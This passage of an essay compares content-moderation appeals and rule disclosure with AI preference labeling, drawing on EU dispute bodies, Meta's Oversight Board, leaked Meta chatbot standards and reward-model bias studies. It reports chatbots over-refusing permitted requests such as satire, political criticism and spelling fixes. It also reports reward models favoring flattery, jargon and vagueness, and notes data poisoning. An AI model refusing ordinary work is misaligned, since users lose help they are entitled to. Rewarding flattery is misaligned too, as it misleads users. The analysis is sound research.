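Maynard suggests that platforms may lose so often at the outside bodies because the cases that get that far are stronger, or because platforms review their own decisions too generously. A simpler explanation is that platforms often don't send the outside body the disputed post, and the body then decides in the user's favor by default.

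According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), this Article 21 body overturned 1,714 platform decisions and upheld 1,193 after reviewing the content between April 2025 and March 2026. It decided another 7,378 disputes against the platforms by default. Platforms lost 88 percent of all disputes decided, but only 59 percent of those in which the Centre reviewed the content. Default decisions were most common for suspended accounts. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but could review the content in fewer than 150, and it overturned only 35 percent of the suspensions it reviewed.

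A user who wins may still not get the post back. User Rights, another dispute body, found that TikTok ended up handling content as the body recommended in nearly 90 percent of cases, compared with about 13 percent for Meta's platforms. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, which has an interest in showing that platforms should cooperate more. But that interest doesn't easily explain the gap between TikTok and Meta, since the same body measured both. Appeals Centre Europe still doesn't receive consistent information about whether platforms carry out its decisions.

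### Why overturn rates mislead

Platforms' overturn rates vary widely. In Maynard's figures, the shopping site SHEIN reversed 93.5 percent of the decisions that users complained about, while YouTube reversed 9.6 percent. SHEIN's error rate across everything it removed could be lower, because people choose whether to appeal, and those who do may differ from those who don't.

Suppose a platform removes a million posts. Users appeal 5 percent of the removals, and the platform reverses 40 percent of those. If 5 percent of the other removals are also wrong, the total is much larger than the appeals suggest:

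| | Removals | Wrong removals |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Not appealed | 950,000 | 47,500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 67,500 |

The appeals reveal 20,000 of the 67,500 errors, fewer than a third. The overturn rate is 40 percent, but only 6.75 percent of all removals were wrong. The total number of errors would be 29,500 if 1 percent of the unappealed removals were wrong and 210,000 if 20 percent were, but the overturn rate would still be 40 percent.

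A platform can also change its overturn rate without making better decisions. If it hides the appeal button, perhaps only users with the strongest cases will persist, and the rate will rise. If it makes appeals effortless, more people with weak cases will appeal, and the rate will fall. Penalties for appealing also affect the rate. In the second half of 2025, YouTube decided 7 million complaints and issued 1.5 million suspensions for complaints it considered manifestly unfounded.

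The remedy is to check a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed. If reviewers check 1,000 of the 950,000 and find 50 errors, the true share is probably between 3.6 and 6.4 percent, which puts the total between about 55,000 and 80,000. Facebook's weekly audits already used random samples, so it could have made this estimate if its auditors recognized the errors. Checking removals would still miss harmful posts that the platform left up.

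### What the Oversight Board can change

Meta's Oversight Board hears disputes about individual posts and also reviews the rules behind them. Users can apply after exhausting Meta's own appeals, and Meta can also refer cases. The Board chooses which to hear. Its decision on a post binds Meta unless carrying it out could break the law (Oversight Board, 2024). Meta must respond publicly to the Board's recommendations about rules within 60 days, though it can reject them.

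Changing a rule affects far more people than ruling on a single post. One of the Oversight Board's cases concerned "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". It had caused more removals on Meta's platforms than any other word, because Meta treated it as praise whenever it appeared near the name of someone on its list of dangerous people. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's report on its first five years, says that the daily number of posts containing the word and viewed more than 50,000 times rose by 19.5 percent after Meta adopted most of the Board's recommendations. The Board's own staff measured this, and news events could explain part of the rise.

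It is harder to establish how often Meta follows the Board's advice, because the figures below don't show how many recommendations it has carried out in full. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, reports that Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. The Board's five-year report puts the share implemented at 75 percent, but Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both Board members, describe roughly the same share as adopted "either whole or in part" in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gives 74 percent, which includes work in progress and work that Meta says it already does. Meta's *H2 2024 Report on the Oversight Board* gives 80 percent, which includes recommendations that Meta was still assessing.

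Critics complain that the Board hears very few cases. It issued 53 case decisions in 2024, while in February of that year alone Meta received more than 7 million appeals about posts removed under its hate speech rules. Critics also complain that the Board can't stop Meta from changing a rule without consulting it. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest* reports that Meta did this when it changed its fact-checking and moderation, and that a coalition of more than 250 advocates and fact-checkers then called on the Board's members to resign.

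The third complaint is that Meta pays for the Board. An irrevocable trust holds the money, so Meta can't retaliate against a decision by taking back what it has already committed, but it can put the Board's future at risk by declining to commit more. According to sources in Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026, might end it after 2028, and was referring fewer cases. Quartz (2026) reports that the Board later announced additional money, without disclosing the amount, and said Meta had reaffirmed that it would keep referring difficult questions.

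### When there is no decision to reverse

A successful appeal in moderation usually restores a post or an account, but reversing a preference label would do almost nothing for the person who complained. Suppose a reward model is trained on 10,000 labels for similar pairs, and 73 percent of them favor answer A. Changing one label from B to A raises that share by 0.01 percentage points and the gap between the model's scores for A and B by about 0.0005, which would not change the chatbot's answers.

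If a chatbot refuses to write a satirical poem, the refusal may come from preference labels, but it may also come from example answers, the developer's instructions or a separate safety filter, and even the company may not know which.

European law is beginning to cover chatbots, but mostly in ways other than appeals. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists the duties that will apply from January 2027, which include risk assessments, independent audits and access to data for researchers. These could expose a pattern of bad answers, but none of them gives a user a way to contest a particular answer.

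Patterns are also easier to prove than individual faults. In July 2026 the Oversight Board published a test in which it asked ten commercial AI models from six providers for political criticism. EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions* (2026) reports that the models refused 34 percent of requests involving places that restrict speech, compared with 14 percent for places that protect it better. A user who got one refusal couldn't have discovered this difference. The test doesn't show whether labels caused it, but it identifies a type of request that developers could investigate.

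Companies can sort users' complaints in the same way. Suppose 400 people report that a chatbot wouldn't correct the spelling of a message because it contained a slur. Those reports show that the problem exists but, like an overturn rate, they don't show how common it is. To find out, the company should draw a random sample of similar requests and count the refusals. If the chatbot refused 3 of 500 requests, a few labels or an unusual phrasing may be to blame, but if it refused 300, the company should look at the guideline.

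### Public comment on a model's rules

OpenAI has asked the public about its rules more directly. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four answers per prompt, for at least five prompts, and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's model specification, so that OpenAI could find where people disagreed with the rules.

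People agreed with the AI's rankings about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI looked for changes that would bring the specification closer to people's views. Researchers proposed some after reading the responses, and a model generated others. The researchers noticed concerns that the model missed, such as those about indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they were impractical.

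In Coyne's terms, the participants provided evidence about public opinion but had no authority over the result. OpenAI chose the prompts and made the final decisions. It lists among the study's limitations that it never showed participants the proposed changes to check that it had understood their views, which would have been fairly easy to do. The AI ranker had also learned from human preferences, so it may have read the specification the way people would like it to be read. If so, the 80 percent agreement could make the written rules look more popular than they are.

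OpenAI also accepts comments outside such studies. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists feedback forms and public criticism among the sources of rule changes, and explains that a public specification helps people tell whether an odd answer is a mistake or intended. This is useful to someone who wants to complain, because the company should fix the model if a rule forbids the answer, but the person has to argue against the rule if it allows the answer. OpenAI's staff approve the final changes, and the company acknowledges that training can lag behind them. A critic who persuades OpenAI to change a rule may have to wait for a later model to see any difference.

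In *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel objects that Anthropic's long constitution for Claude contains nothing about appeals and provides for no independent review. She wants users to receive an explanation when a decision materially affects them and to have ways to contest harmful answers, unexplained refusals and patterns of error. Her criticism concerns the document, and Anthropic may handle complaints in other ways. Letting users contest patterns of error is more practical than letting them appeal each refusal, because a company can investigate a pattern without tracing it to any particular label.

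Nossel, Yoshino and Lemos all sit on the Oversight Board, and all recommend independent oversight of AI companies. In October, the Board made the same case to AI developers in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). The Board could benefit from new clients now that Meta's support is uncertain, so its members are not neutral, but they have more experience than almost anyone of what such a panel needs. Yoshino and Lemos ask for irrevocable funding, fixed terms, members from around the world, published reasons and a clear distinction between binding decisions and advice. They don't explain what a binding decision would require when there is no post to restore.

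### A ruling that covers a class of labels

The Board has dealt with a similar problem at Meta. When a moderator finds that an image breaks the rules, Meta can add it to a bank, and software then removes every copy that anyone posts. In 2022 the Board heard a case about a cartoon of police violence in Colombia that Meta had wrongly banked. If Meta had restored only one user's post, the software would have kept removing the others. The Board therefore urged Meta to reassess banked images when many users appealed successfully, and to remove wrongly banked ones from the bank quickly. Meta set up a team to manage the banks better and a system to detect sudden spikes in wrong removals.

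A reward model applies a mistaken labeling rule to every similar request, so an outside panel could rule on the whole class of labels. Suppose users in Canada complain that a chatbot refuses to write satirical poems about certain foreign presidents. The panel chooses one complaint and asks the company to test 400 similar requests, 200 about leaders of countries that punish such satire and 200 about other leaders. The chatbot refuses 70 requests in the first group and 30 in the second.

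The company then shows the panel its guideline and a sample of the labels. The guideline tells labelers to prefer a refusal when a request "may be unlawful", and many of them have applied the laws of the president's country instead of the user's. The panel rules that a foreign leader's local laws are no reason to refuse a user in Canada, and publishes its reasons. The company must then:

1. Rewrite the rule and find the labels it affected, including those on satirical stories and cartoons.
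2. Relabel them, retrain the reward model and use it to train the next version of the chatbot.
3. Repeat the 400 requests, with some new ones added, and publish the refusal rates by an agreed date.

The ruling should bind the company to these steps rather than to a particular answer, since nobody can guarantee how a chatbot will respond to every request. The panel also needs to approve the boundaries of the class, or the company could relabel only poems about the one president in the complaint. If a separate safety filter had caused the problem, relabeling would not have helped, and the panel would have had to order a different remedy.

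Such a panel would be expensive. Quartz reports that Meta had earlier committed at least $30 million a year to the Oversight Board. At that rate, 53 case decisions a year would cost more than half a million dollars each, though the money also pays for the Board's other work. Spending that much on one poem makes little sense, but it may be reasonable for a rule that affects millions of requests.

### The case against appeals

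There are good reasons to doubt that appeals belong in preference labeling. A moderation decision takes something from an identifiable person, who deserves an explanation and a chance to get it back, whereas a preference label takes nothing from anyone in particular. A user who dislikes an answer can rephrase the question or try another chatbot. Random audits are also a better way to find errors than complaints, which come from a self-selected minority.

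Complaints also give extra influence to people who organize. Appeals Centre Europe attributes its record number of disputes in March 2026 to strong engagement from user groups. Those groups may well have been right, but if a company changed its labels whenever enough people complained, the best-organized campaign would decide what its guideline says.

Much of this is correct. An individual right to reverse a decision has no useful equivalent for a preference label, and AI companies shouldn't pretend to offer one. But random auditors normally check labels against the guideline, so if the guideline is wrong, they will mark bad labels as correct. In the example of the satirical poems, an auditor who read "unlawful" as the labelers did would have found nothing to report, so someone outside the company had to object.

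Rephrasing the question doesn't help much if the user doesn't know that anything is wrong. People notice refusals, but they may not notice when a chatbot leaves out a risk or presents only one side of a political dispute. Complaints will therefore overrepresent refusals, much as appeals against removals miss the harmful posts that a platform left up. A panel that heard only users' complaints would tend to make a chatbot more permissive, so panels should also take cases from labelers, doctors, researchers and others who can recognize bad answers that users were happy with.

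Organized campaigns are a manageable danger if complaints determine only what the company investigates. A thousand identical messages could then put a rule on the panel's agenda, but the panel would still decide the case on its merits, and a random sample would show how often the problem occurs.

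## Publishing the rules and the record of their use

Outside panels can't rule on labeling guidelines, and users can't object to them, without knowing what they say. Platforms kept most of their moderation rules private until leaks, advocates and eventually European law pushed them to publish more. Some AI companies publish long statements of how their chatbots should behave, but they rarely publish the instructions that labelers follow or any record of how labelers apply them.

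### How moderation rules became public

For years Facebook published short, general community standards while its moderators worked from a much longer internal document. Reporters obtained parts of that document in 2017. CJR's *Facebook pulls back the curtain on what kinds of speech it tolerates* (2018) describes the controversy over The Guardian's leak, which showed that moderators were supposed to leave up threats against women, children and ethnic groups if the threats weren't too specific. ProPublica published the slide about white men also in 2017.

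Facebook published its internal guidelines the following April. Writing for the company in *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process*, Bickert (2018) said it did so to help people understand where it drew the line and to let experts suggest improvements. The new standards were 27 pages long, according to *Facebook Tries to Bring More Transparency to Opaque Set of Guidelines* (Lev-Ram, 2018).

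Bickert wrote that Facebook's public standards now "closely mirror" the internal ones, but this was at best incomplete. Within about a year, The New York Times had obtained 1,400 pages of the company's other instructions, roughly 50 for every page Facebook had published.

The 27 pages were still useful. Bickert attributed most wrong decisions to human error and fewer to unclear rules, but nobody outside Facebook could check her claim while the rules were secret. After publication, someone whose post disappeared could at least compare the post with the rule. If the post didn't break the rule, the moderator had probably made a mistake. If it did, the person could argue that the rule was wrong.

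Two weeks later, a group of civil society organizations and academics published the Santa Clara Principles, a set of minimum standards for moderation. The group asked platforms to publish the number of posts and accounts they removed, notify each affected user and offer an appeal. It also asked them to publish the guidelines reviewers used, with examples of permitted and prohibited posts. The group expanded the principles in 2021, but compliance remained voluntary.

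### What Europe's database shows

The Digital Services Act made some of this compulsory. Article 14 requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions what they restrict and how they moderate, including how they use algorithms and human review. Article 15 requires regular reports with figures on complaints, automated moderation and its error rate. Article 24 requires platforms to send the "statement of reasons" they give each restricted user to a public database run by the European Commission. None of these articles clearly requires a platform to publish its moderators' full instructions.

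The database was new because it gave researchers something close to raw data. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls it revolutionary compared with audits and platforms' own summaries. It is also unusually large. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analyzed all 353 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days, or about 3.5 million a day.

All eight platforms met the legal requirements, but most left out informative details that were optional on the form. A significant fraction of the early data was also inconsistent, either internally or with the platforms' own reports. For example, *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their transparency reports, yet their entries in the database included no fully automated actions. The platforms may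 have defined "fully automated" differently in the two places. Researchers noticed the conflict only because the law required both disclosures.

*When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) examined whether platforms had fixed these problems by the time of a major election and found that the problems persisted.

Poor design of the form may partly explain why platforms often choose a catch-all category, which can look evasive. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) compared the database's categories with the rules in platforms' terms and conditions and found that they partly covered different subjects. Some categories also overlapped, so one rule could plausibly fit several of them. The paper's evidence can't establish how much the design contributes to the use of catch-all categories, and there was only modest agreement between the AI classifier behind some of its results and the one person who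 checked it.

Even a complete form would leave out a lot. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) examined what a record must preserve for someone to understand a decision later, and applied ten questions to the database's format and to 25 real statements. Every published statement names the platform and shows whether the decision was automated. The paper doesn't treat the gaps as a defect, because the database exists to provide transparency at scale and must exclude personal data. But researchers can't see the posts whose removals they count, so they can't tell whether moderators applied the rule correctly. They would need audit results for that.

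AI companies face the same limit. Many of the prompts that labelers read come from private conversations, so a company can't simply publish its labels, but it can publish its guideline and statistics about the labels.

### What AI companies publish

Three kinds of document are easy to confuse, because people call all of them "the rules":

| Kind of document | Moderation | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
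| Statement of intended behavior | Community standards | OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution |
| Operational guideline | Known Questions, training slides | Project Lily's guides, GlobalLogic's guidelines |
| Statistics on how workers applied it | Transparency reports, the EU database | Agreement figures in research papers |

OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024, and Anthropic published a new, much longer constitution for Claude in January 2026. Both documents give reasons as well as rules, and both have a role in training. OpenAI said in 2024 that it intended to use the Model Spec as a guideline for researchers and labelers. Anthropic says Claude uses the constitution to help produce training data, including rankings of possible answers.

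Neither document shows what a labeler has on screen. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to correct the spelling of a message that contains a slur. The Model Spec lets users transform their own material, so a reader can infer that the chatbot should help. A labeler may have to choose between the corrected message with and without a warning, and the operational guideline could favor either. OpenAI has separate guides for Project Lily's contractors, and the public knows about them only because of a leak.

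The best evidence on what companies disclose comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41. That exaggerates the decline, since 55 of the indicators were new, others had become stricter and the list of companies had changed. However, seven of the nine companies included in both years scored lower. Companies also cooperated less. Of those contacted, 30 percent agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

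The table compares two parts of the Index. "Behavior policy" has four indicators, including whether a company discloses what its model may and may not do. "Data acquisition" has 12, two of which concern people who create or label data. One covers the instructions the company gives them, and the other covers their pay, location and protections.

| Company | Behavior policy | Data acquisition |
|---|---|---|
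| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 100% | 92% |
| Anthropic | 100% | 25% |
| Google | 75% | 33% |
| Meta | 75% | 33% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 8% |
| xAI | 75% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 67% | 31% |

OpenAI got no points for either labeling indicator, and Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records "Not disclosed" for both. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic discloses that it uses data-labeling services and paid contractors, but that does not reveal what it tells them. Meta earned the point for instructions in 2024 but lost it in 2025.

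IBM earned both points, and AI21 Labs must have too. AI21 Labs scored 92 percent, so it missed only one of the 12 indicators, and that was the one for licensed data sources, which only IBM disclosed.

Full marks on the Index don't mean that the public can read a developer's labeling guideline. If a vendor manages the labelers, the Index covers the developer's instructions to the vendor, which may differ from what the vendor tells the labelers. A developer can also earn the point for labor practices by stating that it doesn't know what they are.

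The Index has no indicators for agreement, escalation or relabeling. The available figures, such as the 73 percent agreement OpenAI reported for InstructGPT, come mostly from research papers and don't describe the labels behind today's chatbots.

### Meta's chatbot standards

In August 2025, an internal Meta operational guideline called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" became public against the company's wishes when Reuters described it. According to the Reuters report in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the document ran to more than 200 pages and defined acceptable chatbot behavior for the staff and contractors who built and trained Meta's AI products.

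Some of its rules were unremarkable. Chatbots couldn't encourage users to break the law or give definitive medical advice with phrases such as "I recommend". But the standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They prohibited hate speech, with an exception that let a chatbot argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. A chatbot could also invent a story that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as it added that the story was untrue.

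Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages about romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called those passages erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies. He said Meta hadn't revised the other passages Reuters had raised, and the company declined to share the updated document. US Senator Markey's office objected in a letter to Meta that the company had used these guidelines internally and changed them only after Reuters exposed them. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that Meta later added rules for teenagers' use of its chatbots.

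Stone's defense shows why publishing a policy isn't enough. If Meta's policy did prohibit sexualized role play with minors, as he said, it would have reassured anyone who read it while contractors worked from a guideline that allowed romantic conversations with children. Facebook's instructions for Myanmar had also contradicted its announced ban on an extremist group. A summary of the hate speech rule would have misled readers too, because the problem was in the exception.

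More internal approval probably wouldn't have helped, because according to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had already approved it. If Meta had published the examples, parents and pediatricians would have objected to the passage about children almost immediately. The prospect of publication might also have led someone at Meta to remove the passage beforehand. A confidential review by child-safety specialists could have achieved the same result, if Meta had listened to them.

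Publication wouldn't necessarily have fixed the rest. Reuters' questions led Meta to remove the passages about children, but the company had no comment on the one about race. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that she was puzzled by that passage, since allowing a user to post troubling material is different from producing it. Her distinction suggests a weakness in borrowing too directly from moderation. The standards defined acceptable answers, which weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so a labeler couldn't use them to choose the better of two acceptable answers.

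### Reasons to keep a guideline private

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, found it understandable that Meta kept the document confidential. He was also frustrated, because such documents are some of the best evidence of how a chatbot is likely to behave. Some of the reasons companies have for secrecy are better than others.

Publishing the rules might help users exploit them. Under Facebook's old rule on threats, someone who knew that moderators looked for three details out of four could have avoided removal by including only two. This is a real drawback, though users could already learn a good deal by posting and seeing what moderators removed. Since 2015, Google has published its guidelines for people who rate search results, even though website owners have a strong financial motive to exploit them.

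A labeling guideline gives users less to exploit than a content moderation rulebook does. Users can't make a chatbot trained on thousands of labels give a particular answer by pointing out that the answer complies with the guideline. The exception is a rule that shows exactly how much detail about a weapon is too much, which could help someone phrase a request. A company can withhold those pages from the public and let an outside expert read them.

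The risk that workers, too, will exploit the guidelines is a poor reason not to publish them, since labelers already have them. A company does need to keep secret its gold labels, which decisions it will audit, and the signs it uses to detect AI-written work. Facebook's moderators knew the rulebook, but they couldn't predict which of their decisions an auditor would check.

Google raised a related worry with the Index, that details of its training data could help people poison it by planting material that corrupts a model. That could justify not disclosing which websites a company collects text from. But publishing a labeling guideline doesn't give outsiders a way to add labels. The contractor who told Cox about deliberately choosing the worst answers already had access to the task.

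**Competitors might copy the guidelines.** Anthropic's entry in the Index describes the missing information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Moderation is an imperfect guide here because few people choose a social network for its definition of hate speech, while many choose a chatbot for the quality of its answers. A labeling guideline may contain years of work on what makes an answer good. But companies show these guidelines to hundreds or thousands of contractors, often through vendors that also serve their competitors. IBM and AI21 Labs disclosed their instructions, evidently judging the risk acceptable. Wan and colleagues note that both sell mainly to businesses, which have more reason than ordinary consumers to ask how a company made its model. A reasonable compromise would be to publish rules on safety, health and politics immediately and rules on style a year later.

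**People might misread isolated examples.** Meta's standards included a picture of Taylor Swift holding an enormous fish as an acceptable way to deflect a request for a topless picture of her. Without that explanation, the example seems absurd. Facebook's list of permitted threats looked like approval of violence, though the rule was meant to separate credible threats from angry talk. Leaks make this problem worse because a reporter may obtain the example without the reason for it. Context would not have made the passage about children defensible, but a company that publishes its own guideline can present each example with its reason.

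**Companies might write a second, secret guideline.** Facebook's experience supports this worry more than any of the others. It published 27 pages but did not publish the files that moderators used every day. A company that knows critics will read its labeling guideline may make the public version vague and put the difficult examples in training slides or a chat room. An outside auditor should therefore be able to open the labeling screen, see every instruction that labelers receive and compare it with the published text.

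### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) now covers ChatGPT, at least in part. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to be designated a very large online search engine, as Stanciuc reported in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the threshold as 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function alone has 159.1 million, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine.

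The designation won't put preference labels in the public database, because Article 24 covers online platforms, not search engines, and a label doesn't restrict anything a user has posted. It is also unclear how far the new duties extend beyond search to ordinary chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

Researchers may be able to obtain more than the public. Under Article 40, approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks, and AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate how Google's AI summaries affect news sites. From January 2027, a researcher could ask OpenAI for its labeling rules on health questions, arguing that they affect public health. Nobody knows yet whether regulators would support such a request.

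The EU's AI Act applies to far more models but requires little public disclosure about labeling. Developers must publish a summary of their training data. The accompanying code of practice includes a form for describing how they annotated data, but that information is for regulators. Wan and colleagues point out that the code only encourages companies to consider publishing what they document.

In the United States, the closest requirements come from California. A law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including the types of labels in it. A description such as "preference labels from paid contractors" might be enough to comply. A second California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, mainly concerns catastrophic risks. Neither law requires a company to publish the instructions it gives its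 labelers.

### A model disclosure

Companies may find disclosure easier if they have an example to follow. In 2025, the Index's researchers gave companies sample disclosures for the first time, and IBM copied the format for almost every indicator.

The EU database suggests how to design such a format. Every field should be required, because platforms left out the optional ones. The topics should match the headings in the company's own guideline, so that few labels end up under "other". Vendors should also report their totals separately to an auditor, because researchers found Facebook's contradiction by comparing two sets of figures.

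An invented company's report for July to September might read as follows.

**Guideline:** *Version 14, in force since August 3. The full text is public except for four pages on weapons. An outside auditor has read those pages and confirmed that labelers see no other instructions.*

**Change log:** *Version 14 changes the rule on health questions. Old rule: if the user reports no symptom, prefer the answer that deals with the question directly. New rule: prefer the answer that gets a person in danger to help in time, even if they feel well. Reason: the old rule favored a dangerous answer about a paracetamol overdose. We relabeled 9,000 comparisons, and the preferred answer changed in 700.*

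**Labelers:** *1,200 people in Canada and Kenya, employed by two vendors. Pay and the median time per comparison appear by country in the appendix. The 85 labelers with medical training judged all questions about medication. AI raters produced 42 percent of labels, and the appendix gives the models and prompts we used.*

**Results by topic:**

| Topic | New labels | From AI raters | Two people agreed | Escalated | Discarded | Old labels redone |
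|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 40,000 | 25% | 74% | 2,000 (5%) | 3% | 9,000 |
| Slurs and hate speech | 10,000 | 10% | 66% | 900 (9%) | 4% | 0 |
| Politics | 15,000 | 0% | 58% | 150 (1%) | 2% | 0 |
| Writing and style | 120,000 | 55% | 67% | 960 (0.8%) | 12% | 0 |

*Agreement comes from 1,000 comparisons per topic that two people judged without knowing it, before we discarded any labels.*

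With samples of that size, each agreement figure is accurate to within about three points. The last condition keeps filtering from inflating the figures. The column for discarded labels shows how much was filtered, and it raises a question about writing and style, where the company discarded 12 percent of labels.

The results for politics also look odd. Two labelers agreed only slightly more often than chance, yet labelers escalated just 1 percent of comparisons. That may be what the company wanted if it hired a representative group for their opinions, but if it hired them to apply its policy, many are probably guessing.

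Labelers escalated 9 percent of the comparisons involving slurs, so the rule on slurs probably needs work. If the next change log shows no revision to it, a journalist or researcher can ask the company what it did with the 900 escalated cases.

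## Checking whether moderation's failures appear in reward data

A company could publish every figure in that report and still have biased labels, because agreement rates don't reveal a bias that most labelers share. Researchers have looked for several of moderation's known failures in preference labels and in reward models. These are separate tests, since a reward model can be biased for reasons unrelated to its labels.

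### Dialect

In 2019 Sap and colleagues reported that labelers and detection software were more likely to mark tweets in African American English as offensive. A platform that trains a filter on such labels will wrongly remove more posts by Black users. In *Rejected Dialects* (2025), Mire, Aysola and colleagues looked for a similar bias in 17 popular reward models.

The researchers removed programming questions from RewardBench, which left 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. Software then translated the prompts and answers from mainstream English into African American English, using ten grammar rules and ten rules that change spelling to match pronunciation. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

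After translation, all 17 models were less likely to give the better answer the higher score. The drop averaged 4 percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 of the models. One model had correctly favored a refusal to the question about the PIN, but after translation it favored an answer that supplied "1234". When a user asked where to have a sick dog euthanized, another model favored a sympathetic answer in the mainstream English version and a flat refusal in the translated one.

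Mire and colleagues also compared the scores for the same answer in both dialects. Every model scored the mainstream version higher on average, with effect sizes (the average difference divided by a measure of how much scores vary) from 0.44 to 1.03. If that measure is the spread of the differences, and those differences follow a bell curve, the mainstream version scored higher in about 67 percent of pairs for the least biased model and 85 percent for the most biased.

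The result was much less clear for texts that people had written. On 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets and their mainstream equivalents, nine models scored African American English higher, six scored mainstream English higher and two showed no clear difference. These texts are a poor match for reward data because they had no prompts and weren't chatbot answers. But the translated texts can sound unnatural. In an earlier test of the spelling rules, reviewers gave the output 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning and only 3.01 for sounding natural. One translated answer asked the user to "uploat" some test results. A reward model that marks down spelling mistakes would score that answer lower even without a bias against the dialect.

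The drop in accuracy is harder to explain this way, because the software translated both answers in each pair, and an equal penalty for odd spelling would not change which one scored higher. Garbled text could still make the better answer harder to recognize. Repeating the test with prompts and answers written by people who speak the dialect would show whether the translation caused the drop.

All 17 models also scored an answer in mainstream English above one translated into African American English when the prompt was in African American English. Whether that is a fault depends on what users want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect trusted a chatbot less, and found it less suited to its role, when it used the dialect instead of standard English. A labeling guideline should therefore state whether an answer's dialect matters.

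The parallel with content moderation is moderately strong. The same people get worse service in both cases, but the experiments tested reward models, not labelers. Mire and colleagues suggest that preference datasets contain too little African American English, which would partly explain the drop in accuracy. In that case the cause would be missing data, whereas Sap and colleagues found bias in the labels.

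### Surface cues

Moderators and filters can react to a word and miss what the post means, as Facebook did when it removed a quotation from the Declaration of Independence. Fasching and Lelkes's *Model-Dependent Moderation* compared seven AI systems that detect hate speech. Some of the test sentences used a slur in a positive statement, such as one calling the group great people. According to Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a moderation tool from Mistral treated these sentences as harmful, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment. This isn't always an error, since a platform might want to remove every slur, but it shows how much one word can affect a system's decision.

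In preference labeling, the equivalent cues are features that make an answer look good without making it better. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to add more of it, then rewrote the results to remove it, so that both versions in each pair were model rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models and three AI raters.

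The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 percent of evaluations. Some of this is ordinary disagreement, which is common even between people, so the results for individual features are more informative. For vagueness and jargon, the models conflicted with people more than half the time, which is worse than chance. For lists, the rate was only about 15 percent, because people also liked lists.

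The researchers also correlated the amount of each feature with the choices. The average correlation was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people, so the model tended to choose answers with more of these features, while people slightly avoided them.

To see whether the labels were responsible, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train the reward models. When only one answer had a list or similar structure, the labels favored it 65.5 percent of the time, compared with 54.4 percent when only one contained jargon. The researchers conclude that reward models may turn small imbalances in the labels into much stronger preferences.

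That may be right, but part of the difference comes from how they counted. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, labels that favor jargon 54.4 percent of the time correspond to a lead of only 0.18 in reward score. If the reward model learned exactly that lead for every pair, it would always score the answer with jargon higher. Counting which answer wins would show a 100 percent preference, even though the model had learned the labels perfectly. Comparing the size of the score gaps would show whether the model had exaggerated the labels' preference for jargon.

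Formatting also matters in other preference data. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studied seven datasets without deciding in advance which features to look for. The researchers' software learned up to 32 ways the two answers in a pair tended to differ, and a language model described each difference in words. The researchers then estimated how each difference changed an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length. As a check, they compared the differences with reasons some labelers had written. About 60 percent of those reasons matched a difference the software had found in the same pair, compared with 33 percent for differences chosen at random.

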